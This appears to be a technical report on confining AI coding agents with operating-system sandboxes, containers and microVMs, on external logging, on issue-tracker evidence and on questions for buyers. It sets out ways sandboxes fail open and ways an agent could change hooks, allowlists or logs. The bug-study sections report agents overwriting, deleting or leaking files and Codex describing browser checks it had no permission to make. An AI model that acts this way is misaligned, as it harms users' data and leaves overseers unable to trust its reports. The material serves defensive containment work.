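The event stream also needs preparation. By default, current versions of Cowork leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments but include users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders. An administrator can include the omitted text for sessions started in the desktop app, but sessions started on the web or a phone send only metadata. According to Anthropic, local sessions send events from the user's device, while cloud sessions send them from Anthropic's servers. To receive the cloud events, the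 collection server must be reachable from the public internet, which gives the operator another exposed service to secure.

Strict network rules can also keep an agent's logs from reaching the operator's collection server. Codex's OpenTelemetry export is off by default, and OpenAI says the export can't reach the server when Codex runs with network access turned off. The operator has to allow connections to that server. Cowork automatically adds the collection server to the allowlist when a session runs in the virtual machine and the organisation restricts network access.

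Reducing dependence on the vendor can also make the agent less visible to its operator. The Compliance API excludes Claude Code sessions that use Amazon Bedrock or another outside cloud provider, and sessions authenticated with an API key from Anthropic's developer console. An operator that uses Bedrock to keep model traffic away from Anthropic's servers would need its own event collection and boundary logs in place of Anthropic's transcripts.

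## Confining the whole agent from outside

An operator can confine the whole agent by running it in a sandbox built from operating-system features, a development container, or a microVM. This outer boundary also covers the hooks and local MCP servers that an inner sandbox usually leaves out.

| | Operating-system sandbox | Development container | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Shared with the host | Its own |
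| Files the agent can change | Folders on the host that the operator lists | The container's files and any writable mounts | The virtual machine's files and any writable mounts |
| Main cost | Lists of folders and domains to maintain | An image to build and update | Memory and disk space for each agent |
| Vendor assumption that needs work | State files and a temporary folder must be writable | The home directory must survive rebuilds | The agent expects the user's own settings |

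### Starting the agent inside an operating-system sandbox

The lightest option is the sandbox runtime, which Anthropic publishes separately. The operator starts the runtime, which starts Claude Code inside the same kind of sandbox that normally surrounds only its shell commands. The operator doesn't need to build an image. A Mac needs no extra packages, but Linux needs bubblewrap, which relies on user namespaces that many hosts and containers block.

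By default, the runtime blocks the network and allows writes to only a few folders, which is too strict for Claude Code. The operator has to let Claude Code connect to the servers it needs and write to the project, its own state files and its temporary folder. On Linux, the runtime applies these write permissions only to paths that already exist, so on a new machine the operator has to create the files before the first launch.

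Those writable folders also hold Claude Code's settings, so one session could add hooks for the next to run. To prevent this, Anthropic tells operators to forbid writes to particular files in the folders. The runtime automatically protects some files at the top of the project. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the protected files at launch and misses anything the session creates later. Anthropic also tells operators to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

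If the runtime's settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, using its strict defaults. This is safe, but an operator could wrongly assume that the intended settings had loaded. The runtime is still a research preview, and Anthropic says its settings format may change.

### Development containers

With a development container, the developer's editor runs on the host and connects to the container, where the agent, terminal and build tools run. The project folder is usually mounted from the host, so the agent's edits appear immediately in the developer's own copy.

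Rebuilding the container discards its home directory, including the agent's login and history. To preserve them, Anthropic recommends mounting a persistent volume at `~/.claude` and setting `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` to the same path. According to its guide to development containers, this variable also moves `.claude.json` into that folder, which its list of state files doesn't make clear. Without the variable, Claude Code repeats its first-launch setup after every rebuild. Setting it would probably also let Eclipse Che's users avoid the separate mount that caused many of their errors.

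Claude Code can't be set to skip permission prompts when it runs as root, so the container image needs an ordinary account for unattended jobs. Claude Code also updates itself inside the container by default, so an operator who wants every developer to have the same version has to install a fixed one and turn updates off.

An organisation can put its managed settings in the container image, but the instructions for building the image are normally in the project's repository, so anyone who can edit the repository can remove the step that adds them. Developers can also ignore the container, since Claude Code runs without one. Anthropic calls a shared development container a convention and suggests using device management to stop people running the agent outside it.

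OpenAI warns that a malicious project can send out anything inside a development container, including Codex's credentials. Anthropic gives the same warning about running Claude Code in one without permission prompts. Both companies recommend development containers only for trusted repositories.

The persistent volume makes the problem worse. It stores a working login so that developers don't have to log in repeatedly, but every command in the container may be able to read that login. OpenAI's example container also keeps Codex's configuration in a persistent mount. Operators can at least keep other secrets out of the container. Anthropic advises against mounting SSH keys or cloud credentials, and prefers tokens that expire soon or work for only one repository.

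### A private machine for each agent

Docker Sandboxes run each agent in its own microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent's account can use administrator rights inside the virtual machine, because Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain the agent. The agent can therefore install packages and change system files without gaining administrator rights on the host.

Each virtual machine also has its own Docker Engine, the service that builds and runs containers, which coding agents often need to test software. An agent in an ordinary container could use the host's engine, but this would give it full access to the host. Running Docker inside the container avoids that but usually requires the extra privileges that weakened one Cursor user's container. The virtual machine's own engine lets the agent build and run containers without either problem.

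Some connections to the host remain. If an operator registers a local MCP server through Docker's gateway, the server runs on the host and can use the host's Docker Engine. SSH agent forwarding is on by default, so programs in the virtual machine can use the developer's keys to log in to other systems or sign data, although the keys stay on the host. Operators who don't want the agent to use the keys this way can turn forwarding off.

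### Mounting the project or working on a clone

Docker's usual start command mounts the current project folder in the virtual machine with write access. Docker's *Architecture* explains that the folder keeps the same path as on the host, so error messages refer to locations the developer can find. Changes made on the host or in the virtual machine appear immediately in the other.

This is convenient, but it leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the developer's files. A project can contain scripts and settings that run automatically when a developer commits code, builds the program or opens the folder in an editor. If the agent changes one of them, it can later run on the host, outside the virtual machine. Docker tells users to review the agent's changes as they would a contribution from someone they don't trust. An ordinary Git comparison isn't enough, because it doesn't show changes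 to the hooks that Git runs.

In clone mode, Docker mounts the repository read-only so the agent cannot change it, and the agent works on a private copy inside the virtual machine. The developer later fetches the agent's commits and chooses which to use. Several agents can work on the same repository without interfering with each other.

In clone mode, the agent can still read the original files through a read-only mount, including files that Git ignores, such as the `.env` files in which developers often keep passwords. Docker recommends storing secrets outside the project folder or using its credential proxy. An operator can also create a sandbox with no project folder from the host, but the agent then needs another way to get the code.

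### Settings that stay on the host

The agent's account in the virtual machine has its own home directory, so the agent doesn't read the user's `~/.claude` or `~/.codex` folder. In *Docker Sandbox + Claude*, a thread on Docker's forum, a user complained that the sandbox ignored all their plugins, rules and hooks. Mounting the folder read-only didn't help, because Claude Code looked for its settings in the virtual machine's home directory. A reply suggested building a custom template containing the settings. The user was already planning to do that but thought it should be unnecessary.

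Docker now makes an exception for skills, which are reusable instructions for an agent. It keeps them in a store on the host and gives sandboxes read-only access to that store by default. For other settings, Docker recommends using the project's own files.

Leaving the home folder out of the sandbox prevents the agent from reading old transcripts or changing the settings that Claude Code uses on the host. But it also leaves out any rule the developer wrote there to stop Claude from reading certain files. The project's settings still apply, even though a stranger may have written them. Docker also starts agents without approval prompts, reasoning that the sandbox makes them unnecessary.

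Organisations that run an agent in a virtual machine should check that their managed settings still apply there. If an administrator delivers the settings as a file on each laptop, the virtual machine presumably won't contain that file. The administrator could add it to the virtual machine's template or deliver the settings from the vendor's servers.

### Docker's claims and one university's trial

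Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) states a goal of delivering "the strongest agent isolation in the market" and ends with "There is no tradeoff." These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The article reasonably argues that a separate kernel and Docker Engine are safer than the alternatives, but it includes no comparative security test. It also calls startup fast without giving a time.

Docker's technical documentation lists higher resource use as a tradeoff of its sandboxes, since each needs a virtual machine and an engine. The sandboxes don't share container images, so ten agents that need the same image store ten copies. Files on a network drive are slow to use. A sample sandbox in Docker's guide has four processors and 4 GB of memory, which a laptop could provide more easily for one agent than for several.

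Developers also have to sign in with a Docker account, and a company firewall has to allow Docker's servers as well as the agent vendor's. Local sandboxes are free, but Docker charges for central policies and audit logs, the features a large organisation is most likely to need.

Technical staff at the University of Cambridge are trying Docker Sandboxes with Claude Code. The university's *Using docker sbx to run Claude Code sandboxes* describes how the recommended network policy blocked access to the university's GitLab server, which holds its code and container images. The error looked the same as a failed login, and only Docker's policy log showed the cause. The agent couldn't change the policy from inside the sandbox, so a person had to allow the server from the host.

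Staff then moved the list of allowed servers into a file in the project, so colleagues could share it and review changes. The agent can also edit that file, and a change takes effect the next time someone creates the sandbox. Cambridge therefore tells staff to review edits before merging them. The university still calls the work an experiment, partly because it depends on commands that Docker may change or remove. Its guide also excludes anyone with an older Intel Mac, which Docker doesn't support.

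### Sandlock and the cost of confining each command

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox light enough to start for every command, whereas a microVM usually starts once and serves a whole session. The sandbox uses Landlock and seccomp for fixed rules, and a supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what the command is doing, such as which server it tries to contact. The design needs neither administrator rights nor a user namespace.

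Wang and Zheng tested ten cases of allowed or forbidden behaviour, and all ten gave the expected result. On their workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command. The same command took roughly 44 times as long in a new Docker container as in Sandlock. That difference matters if an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute, each in a new container, but much less if one container stays open all day. The Redis database ran at almost exactly its normal speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of its normal speed in Docker.

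The overhead can be higher for network traffic. When the supervisor has to check each message, it adds about 35 microseconds to a small exchange, which is insignificant compared with the time a model takes to answer. These results are preliminary and come from one machine, and Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock.

Wang and Zheng did not test a complete coding agent. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once Wang and Zheng let the tools use their temporary folders. An agent's commands could run the same way without changes to its main loop, but the sandbox would not contain the harness, which Wang and Zheng treat as trusted. Sandlock used this way could replace the vendor's inner sandbox, but the operator would still need an outer boundary.

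A harness could also apply Sandlock's fixed rules to itself, if the vendor added the necessary code. Any server list would need exact names, because Sandlock doesn't accept wildcards like those OpenAI publishes. Sandlock also requires Linux 6.12 or later. For machines that run hostile code from several customers, Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM.

### Sending every request through a broker

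*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) puts the harness inside the boundary and gives it almost no direct access to the computer. The agent cannot open its own project files, start programs or connect to the network. It has to send each request to a separate program, called a broker. The broker first works out exactly which file, program or server the request refers to, since a path or command can be misleading. It then applies the operator's policy to decide whether to carry out the request, asks a person when the policy requires it, and records the result.

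Commey built a prototype for macOS and tested it with 46 ordinary operations on a small Python project. It completed 43 of them, with a simulated reviewer approving eight requests. It completed only four of seven longer workflows. The failures included creating a Python virtual environment and building software with a program that starts other programs. The prototype does not let programs start other programs, which build tools do constantly, so many real projects would probably not work without changes to the design.

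The delays are smaller. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk first. Programs that the broker starts take 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than usual. The broker handles one request at a time, and a single agent can read about 200 small files a second, so searching 2,000 files one by one would take about ten seconds.

An unmodified agent could not run in this system. Commey used scripted requests instead of a real agent, and explains that adapting one would mean replacing its tools with calls to the broker. The broker would also have to allow the connection to the model provider, and the operator might have to let the agent read its own installed packages. An operator could in principle make these changes to an open-source agent such as Codex and maintain them through every release, but would probably need the vendor's help with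 a closed product.

### What a boundary leaves to the operator

An outer boundary limits how much damage an agent can do, but it doesn't control how the agent uses the access it has. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* points out that an agent can still misuse the network services it is allowed to reach. For example, if an agent may push code to the university's GitLab server, the virtual machine won't stop it from pushing a harmful change. Cambridge still requires staff to review the agent's work before merging it.

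Operators can reduce this risk by dividing the work. Commey suggests that no agent should have both sensitive data and a way to send it out. Wang and Zheng describe a similar arrangement, in which a process that reads untrusted text has no network access and passes its output to another process with different permissions. A coding agent that uses a remote model can't fully meet Commey's rule, because it sends what it reads to the model provider. The operator can still keep customer data and production passwords away from it.

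The boundary must also be strong enough to withstand recent models' security skills, which the UK AI Security Institute measured in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). For an unfamiliar project on a machine with other valuable data, this favours a microVM over a container that shares the host's kernel. Clone mode would protect the developer's copy of the code, provided the folder contained no secrets. A development container is easier to justify for a team's own code, especially if the team can quickly revoke any credentials inside.

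## Weighing the evidence from issue trackers

Much of the public evidence about confining agents comes from issue trackers, where users report faults in a program and its developers reply. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all have public trackers on GitHub, a site for hosting code. An operator can learn from a tracker that a failure happened, in which version, and what the vendor did about it, but not how common the failure is. Nor can the operator assume that a setup works because nobody has complained.

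### What a single report can establish

The most useful reports let someone else repeat the failure. In one report in Red Hat's tracker, unrelated to AI, a user building system images found that bubblewrap 0.4.1 failed every time in a container with a read-only `/proc`. The user gave the exact package version, the steps and the error message, and pointed to a change in bubblewrap that already fixed the problem. The report also confirms that bubblewrap can fail in containers whichever program calls it, so agent vendors aren't the only ones affected.

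Other reports mix observation with guesswork. In *Linux sandbox*, a July 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user describes an agent that couldn't run commands on Linux. The log shows that part of the agent's sandbox failed to remount a file in `/proc` and that a connection then broke. The agent kept retrying, then asked the user to run the command by hand. The user had already checked that the host allowed user namespaces, which rules out the most common cause. The user guesses that the sandbox was trying to hide details of the host. A reader can rely on the log but would need to check that explanation.

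An issue is much stronger evidence when one of the vendor's developers links it to a change in the code and explains the cause, because someone who knows the program has then confirmed the fault. Many issues never receive that confirmation. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined developers' responses to 255 bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI and two toolkits for building agents. Developers merged a fix to the harness for 62 of them and attributed 39 to the model. In 116 cases, developers joined the discussion without settling where the fix belonged, and in 38 no human developer took part. Users wrote their own fixes for 114 of the bugs, and developers merged 43.

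All 255 bugs depended on something the model did, so developers may respond differently to reports of a sandbox that won't start. Still, an operator can't conclude much from a vendor's silence, which could mean that the vendor disputes the problem, can't reproduce it or hasn't looked at the report.

Even a vendor's refusal to make a change can be useful to operators. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file without asking and proposed that the harness check the file's version before each edit. According to Chen and colleagues, an OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." An operator who reads that exchange knows not to expect a safeguard in the harness soon and can give the agent a separate copy of the project instead.

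### Why the counts mislead

Trackers for popular agents are too busy for anyone to read in full. In *Claude Code Issue Tracker*, azkore (2026) counted about 6,000 open issues in March, with 2,000 to 2,500 new ones arriving each week. Bots accounted for an estimated 49% to 71% of closures. azkore discloses that Claude wrote the analysis, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The wide range for bot closures also suggests that it is hard to tell who closed an issue.

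Anthropic confirmed at least one problem with automatic closing when fixing it. A script closed issues once they had carried a warning label for long enough, and ignored any comments posted since, including those saying the fault was still there. A closed issue from that period may therefore describe a fault that nobody fixed.

Other projects also use automation to clear their backlogs. Next.js's *how we closed 1500 github issues* describes how the web framework's makers used an AI agent to research old reports, then closed 1,462 issues in about three weeks. The number of open issues fell below 1,000, from a peak of 3,109 the year before. Someone who saw only a graph of open issues might think the software had suddenly become much more reliable.

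Duplicate reports make counting harder still. If fifty people report the same fault, the tracker may contain fifty issues, or one issue with a long discussion and 49 closed copies. One report about LangChain, a toolkit in Chen and colleagues' sample, had 81 comments and 124 "thumbs up" reactions. Many people cared about the problem, but these counts don't measure how many had it. A single design decision by a vendor can also produce several issues that look unrelated, as Codex's change of sandbox did.

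Percentages from trackers depend on what the researchers divide by. Chen and colleagues' 255 bugs were 8.4% of the issues that had enough discussion to analyse, but only 0.8% of the 32,373 issues they began with. Neither figure is a failure rate. Working out how often a sandbox fails in a container requires knowing how many people run it in one, and usually only the vendor can collect that number. Even Cursor's figure for the share of requests that run in its sandbox doesn't show how many of the other users tried the sandbox and couldn't start it.

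A survey can reach people who never open an issue. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a new sandbox for Macs, includes a survey of 68 users of coding agents. Of these, 26 were using a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Most of the 35 had never considered it. People who don't run a sandbox can't report problems with it, so trackers reflect the experience of perhaps half of users or fewer. Trackers also wouldn't record the nine current users who said they had no significant difficulties. Among the 33 people who had used a sandbox, the most common complaints were about networking and having to set up tools and logins again, with eight mentions each. The sample is small, and the researchers have their own sandbox to promote, but the complaints match the problems that operators describe with containers and virtual machines.

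Silent failures are the hardest to count. If Claude Code's sandbox fails open, the developer's tests still pass, so the developer has no reason to open an issue. A developer would notice at once if the sandbox blocked the tests. Trackers therefore probably contain far more complaints about sandboxes that are too strict than about sandboxes that never started. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with model behaviour. In 108 of the 255 bugs they studied, the largest group, the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without any warning. In one case, Codex described checking a web page with browser tools that it had no permission to use, and the user could discover this only by comparing the account with the log.

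### Reports that an AI wrote

Many users now ask an AI model to write their bug reports. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works with a coding agent called Pi, complained in May 2026 that these reports contain confident guesses about causes and misleading steps for reproducing the fault. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, Ronacher accepts that there is usually a real problem somewhere in the report. But when he gives such an issue to Pi, the agent treats the wrong diagnosis as evidence and follows it. His standing instruction to the agent now begins, "Do not trust analysis written in the issue."

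Bubblewrap can report similar permission errors whether the container or the host is blocking it, so a model given only the error can easily pick the wrong cause and explain it convincingly. In reports of sandbox failures, the raw log, version number and host details are better evidence than the explanation, whoever wrote it.

### How Codex moved from Landlock to bubblewrap

Codex's Linux sandbox is a good example because OpenAI replaced its main component in early 2026 and publicly explained the repairs. Most of the details come from notes that OpenAI's developers attached to their changes. These are good evidence of what went wrong, but they mainly cover problems that OpenAI decided to act on.

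The original sandbox used Landlock and seccomp. OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details*, from that period, warned that the sandbox might not work in Docker if the host or container didn't support those features, and advised operators to rely on the container for confinement instead. So operators had trouble with containers before bubblewrap arrived.

The older sandbox could also fail on hosts that deny user namespaces, because Codex used namespaces alongside Landlock to make certain folders read-only. After a user reported the failure in issue 9236, *fix: fallback to Landlock-only when user namespaces unavailable* (viyatb-oai, 2026) changed Codex to skip the read-only mounts on such hosts and apply only the Landlock rules. The agent worked again, but with less protection, since protected folders such as `.git` presumably became writable on those hosts.

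Three weeks later, on 4 February, OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): add bwrap support* introduced bubblewrap as an option that was off by default. OpenAI wanted a more uniform way to isolate files, including read-only folders inside writable ones, and finer control over the network. OpenAI then bundled bubblewrap with Codex in *feat(linux-sandbox): vendor bubblewrap and wire it with FFI*, so Codex didn't have to rely on the host for it.

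Keeping the new sandbox optional gave OpenAI time to find faults. One fault affected people who ran Codex as root, the administrator account, inside a container. In *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns*, viyatb-oai (2026) explains that bubblewrap normally creates a user namespace automatically but skips that step for root. Root in a container often lacks the privilege to create the other namespaces directly, so the sandbox failed. Since 5 March, Codex has always asked for the user namespace first.

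OpenAI made bubblewrap the default in version 0.115.0, released between that fix and mid-April. Users then reported failures in at least three more environments.

Codex's bundled copy of bubblewrap failed on Ubuntu, although the system's own copy worked. OpenAI traced the failure to Ubuntu's AppArmor profile for bubblewrap and credited a user's investigation in issue 14919 with the clearest account. Codex then began using the system's copy when one was available, which solved the problem on Ubuntu but made Codex depend on whichever version a distribution supplied. Versions older than 0.9.0 lacked an option that Codex used, so commands failed on older distributions, as a user reported in issue 15283. OpenAI first made Codex fall back to its bundled copy in those cases. By late April, according to OpenAI, Codex instead used the old system copy without that option.

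The remaining environment was WSL2's predecessor, WSL1, which can't create user namespaces. OpenAI had supported it up to version 0.114, but under 0.115.0 commands failed with an obscure bubblewrap error. On 12 April, OpenAI (2026) added a check that detects WSL1 and displays a clear message that it isn't supported.

| Report or fix | Setup | Symptom | OpenAI's response | Position after the changes |
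|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 9236 | Host denies user namespaces | Sandbox setup failed | Use Landlock alone (14 January) | Default sandbox can't start; Codex warns at startup |
| Fix 13624 | Root inside a container | Sandbox couldn't create namespaces | Request a user namespace first (5 March) | Works if the container permits user namespaces |
| Issue 14919 | Ubuntu with AppArmor, version 0.115.0 | Bundled bubblewrap failed | Prefer the system's copy | Works with a suitable system copy |
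| Issue 15283 | Distribution with an old bubblewrap | Sandboxed commands failed | Use the bundled copy, later a compatibility mode | Supported |
| Issue 16076 | WSL1, version 0.115.0 | Commands failed with an obscure error | Refuse with a clear message (12 April) | Unsupported |

The first of these five changes restored part of the sandbox that OpenAI intended, the next three restored it fully, and the last only improved the error message. *codex app windows native and wsl backend bugs* (2026), a Chinese-language list of known faults, correctly marks issue 16076 as closed, but anyone on WSL1 still has to move to WSL2 or the native Windows sandbox, or stay on version 0.114 without any later fixes. An operator who searches a tracker for a known problem therefore has to read how the vendor resolved it.

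The move to bubblewrap gave operators better protection for folders inside the project and more control over the network on ordinary Linux machines that permit user namespaces, but the new default can't start on hardened machines that forbid them. While fixing issue 15283, OpenAI's developers acknowledged that switching back to the Landlock version everywhere weakens the sandbox and breaks some network and file rules. The tracker doesn't show how many Codex users have each kind of machine.

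The sequence also shows how quickly advice goes out of date. In January, an operator whose host blocked namespaces would have got a partial Landlock sandbox automatically, but by late April they would have got a startup warning and had to select the older sandbox themselves. On Ubuntu, the best remedy after March was to install the distribution's own bubblewrap, because Codex uses its bundled copy when it finds no other. Codex also ignores any copy of bubblewrap in the folder where it is working, presumably so that a hostile project can't supply the program meant to confine it. Anyone reading an old forum answer about this should check which version it describes.

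### What published bug studies count

Several research teams have counted faults in coding agents, but none has counted containment failures separately. The categories below are the closest matches in the three studies with the most relevant samples.

| Study | Sample | Size | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Closed bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to December 2025 | 3,864 | Development container or WSL problems: 28 |
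| Chen and colleagues | Issues in Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, to April 2026 | 255 | None |
| Zhong and colleagues | Public reports of agents misusing files, to March 2026 | 290 | "Sandbox misfit": 41 |

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, collected closed issues that developers had labelled as bugs, then removed duplicates, obsolete reports and cases of user error. They developed their categories on 600 issues, 200 from each product, before applying them to the rest. Most of the bugs (67%) stopped a feature from working properly. The most common causes were problems with interfaces to other services (21.4%) and with configuration (15.9%). The model's behaviour caused only 10%.

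The 28 container and WSL problems are 0.7% of the total, but the share of bugs that containers cause could be higher. The researchers gave each bug only one symptom, so they might have filed a sandbox that failed in Docker under command failures. They recorded causes separately, and attributed 48 bugs to security restrictions on the platform. Some of those may be among the 28, so adding the two numbers could count some bugs twice. The researchers may also have excluded other relevant reports as configuration errors or because they were still open.

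Zhang and colleagues also worked from the written reports without reproducing the bugs. They suspect that the low share of model faults partly reflects what people report, since developers complain when something stops their work but often put up with a poor answer. For the same reason, developers would tend not to report a sandbox that silently fails to start.

Chen and colleagues' method excludes most containment failures by design. They wanted bugs that depend on a particular response from the model, so they discarded any that occur before the agent contacts it. That would exclude bugs that stop an agent from starting in a container. A sandbox failure when the agent runs its first command would probably be excluded too, because the model's response didn't cause it. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), which tries to reproduce harness bugs automatically, uses one of its six categories, general utilities,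 mainly to exclude faults that also occur in ordinary software, such as wrong file paths and incompatible libraries. Researchers are understandably most interested in what is new about agents, but many containment failures are old problems with permissions, paths and kernels.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) started with 2,929 posts that mentioned agents or agent-building toolkits, and kept 951. Those 951 describe bugs that developers encountered while building their own agents, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an operator tries to confine a finished product.

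*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the operator's problem most directly. The researchers gathered 290 reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, 205 of them from GitHub and the rest from forums, social media, blogs and a US government vulnerability database. They labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. In 147 reports, a guardrail in the harness had failed in some way. The sandbox was a poor fit in 41, sometimes because it blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor, and sometimes because it let the agent damage files inside the sandbox.

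Those two kinds of misfit call for opposite remedies, so an operator can't tell from the figure of 41 whether sandboxes are generally too strict or too loose. However, Zhong and colleagues describe how the first can lead to the second, when repeated offers to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off. This plausibly explains how a compatibility problem becomes a security problem, though a tracker alone would probably show only the compatibility problem.

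Readers can't use the sample to rank products either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the products have different numbers of users, and Cursor's users often report problems on its own forum. The study includes security researchers' work, so it captures some harm that ordinary users miss. In 8% of the cases where the report made clear whether the affected user noticed the harm, the user never did, typically because the agent had silently leaked a credential.

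A study of containment would need to record details that these studies mostly leave out, such as the host's restrictions, whether the sandbox started, and whether the agent carried on without it. Zhang and colleagues have published their data, so another team could search it for such cases, but the data end in December 2025, before Codex's users began reporting trouble with bubblewrap.

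## Judging containability as a product requirement

Most operators find out how hard an agent is to confine only after they have chosen it. They mount a folder read-only, move the agent into a container or tighten a firewall, and something stops working. Buyers could learn this sooner if vendors had to show before a sale that their agents run under limits someone else sets. Companies could put this requirement in contracts, public bodies could include it in tenders, and regulators could make it a condition of sale.

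The vendor would only have to show that an operator can put a boundary around the product and still use it. It would not have to prove that its model behaves well or that its own sandbox is strong. Anthropic already recommends such a boundary to customers who want to confine more than Claude Code's shell commands. OpenAI warns that Codex's network checks can't fully protect against hostile DNS (the system that turns domain names into network addresses) and advises operators facing that threat to control traffic "at a lower layer too." It seems fair to ask both companies to show that their agents work in the setups they recommend.

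### Who has argued for something similar

Several agent and security companies have asked for part of this. In March 2026, NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on securing AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises them and reports that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning a layer that follows fixed rules. Two think tanks cited attacks that got past model-level defences more than 90% of the time.

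However, a layer outside the model can still be part of the vendor's product. Claude Code's permission rules are fixed and separate from the model, but they are part of Anthropic's harness. A vendor could therefore satisfy these companies without making it any easier for operators to build their own boundaries. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, came closer to addressing the operator's problem when it argued for virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel.

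*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) draws lessons from security incidents involving agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It argues that containment must not depend on a single proxy, container or application policy, and that network limits belong outside the machines an agent controls. For agents under evaluation, it adds that logs and stop mechanisms should use accounts and infrastructure the agent can't reach. A customer who wanted the same separation for a finished product would need the vendor's help, for example with exporting logs.

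*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a mathematical proof about the software around the model. The researchers define the types of action the model can request, then treat the model as a black box that might return any action of those types, however capable or hostile it is. They must then prove that the surrounding software enforces its boundary policy in every case. This is feasible because that software is conventional code, for which proof methods already exist. The guarantee covers only the events, arguments and state represented in the proof, so a flaw in the underlying kernel would presumably fall outside it. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a vendor's assurance, but it would concern the vendor's own boundary, and an operator would still need to know whether the agent can run inside another one.

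All of these proposals assume that limits should not depend on the model's good behaviour. The further claim that vendors should have to accommodate limits the customer chooses rests more on operators' experience than on any of the proposals.

### Seven questions for a buyer

Operators' documented difficulties suggest seven questions, each with an answer that a vendor can demonstrate and a buyer can test.

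| Question | Problem it could prevent | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator move all the agent's state? | The agent fails when its home directory is read-only | A full list of files and the setting that moves each |
| Are settings separate from changing data? | Locking the settings also blocks logs or memory | A normal session with the settings mounted read-only |
| Does the agent run under an arbitrary user ID? | The agent can't write its files on clusters that assign random IDs | A session under a random ID |
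| Does the vendor list the system calls its sandbox needs? | A container's filter stops the sandbox from starting | A seccomp profile for each release |
| Does the vendor list the endpoints the agent needs? | The operator has to allow whole domains | Each host, its purpose and whether it is optional |
| Can the operator make the agent fail closed? | Commands run unprotected without anyone noticing | A session in which the sandbox can't start |
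| Can the operator read logs from outside? | The only record is one that the agent could change | An export to a server that the agent doesn't control |

A buyer could combine several of these in one trial. The buyer would supply a container with a read-only home directory, a random user ID, Docker's default filter and a firewall, and the vendor's agent would have to complete a small coding task in it. If the agent failed, both sides would learn which assumption caused the failure before signing a contract.

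A buyer has reason to ask about logs separately, because many agents keep poor ones. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no logging of security events in 40% of the projects it surveyed, and tamper-evident logs in only 5%. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports 617 security findings from a scan of six open-source agent projects, but that number is less useful to a buyer. The scanner looks for weaknesses in code rather than missing records, and only 134 of the findings were in its highest confidence tier.

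### How three coding agents compare

The vendors' public documentation is enough to attempt most of these questions for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The answers below use Anthropic's sandbox manual as it stood on 21 October 2026 and OpenAI's security manual from 26 May, along with both companies' pages on state files, networks and logging. For Cursor, they use *Terminal* from 10 May and the *sandbox.json reference* from 28 November.

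"Yes" means that an operator can get everything the question describes, even if they have to change a setting. "Partly" means that they can get it only for some files, hosts, sessions or situations. "Not documented" means that these manuals don't contain enough information to answer the question.

| Question | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can all state be moved? | Partly | Yes | Partly |
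| Are settings separate from changing data? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Does it run under an arbitrary user ID? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Are the required system calls listed? | No | No | No |
| Are the required endpoints listed? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Can it fail closed? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Can logs be read from outside? | Partly | Yes | Not documented |

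Of the 21 answers, four are "yes", ten are "partly", three are "no" and four are "not documented".

OpenAI documents environment variables that move all of Codex's state, while Claude Code's variables don't move the user's Git ignore list and may not move `~/.claude.json`. Cursor's temporary folder can be moved, but Cursor gives a fixed path in the home directory for a user's sandbox settings. In *Support for XDG Base Directory specification*, a user asks Cursor to allow its configuration and extensions to be stored outside the home directory.

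**Settings.** Claude Code stores settings and changing data together in `~/.claude.json`. Codex has a separate settings file, but keeps it in the same folder as its changing data. Cursor's sandbox policy also has its own file, but Cursor's manuals don't make clear where it stores the list of commands that may skip the sandbox. Agent Safehouse's *Cursor Agent*, an outside analysis, reports that the list is in a database with the editor's changing state. Locking that database would probably stop the editor from saving its state.

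**User IDs.** Eclipse Che's instructions show that Claude Code can run under a random user ID if its files belong to the right group, but Anthropic doesn't promise this in its manual. Cursor documents a related problem on Linux, where a sandboxed command sees its own user ID as 0, the administrator's, no matter who started the program. A script that passes this ID to Docker could create files with the wrong owner. Cursor supplies the real ID in an environment variable, so developers who know about it can correct such scripts.

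**System calls.** All three vendors name kernel features that their sandboxes need. Cursor, for example, requires Linux 6.2 or later with Landlock and user namespaces. This helps an operator choose a host, but configuring Docker's filter requires a list of the individual system calls the sandbox makes, and none of the three manuals provides one. A Cursor user asked for such a list on the company's forum.

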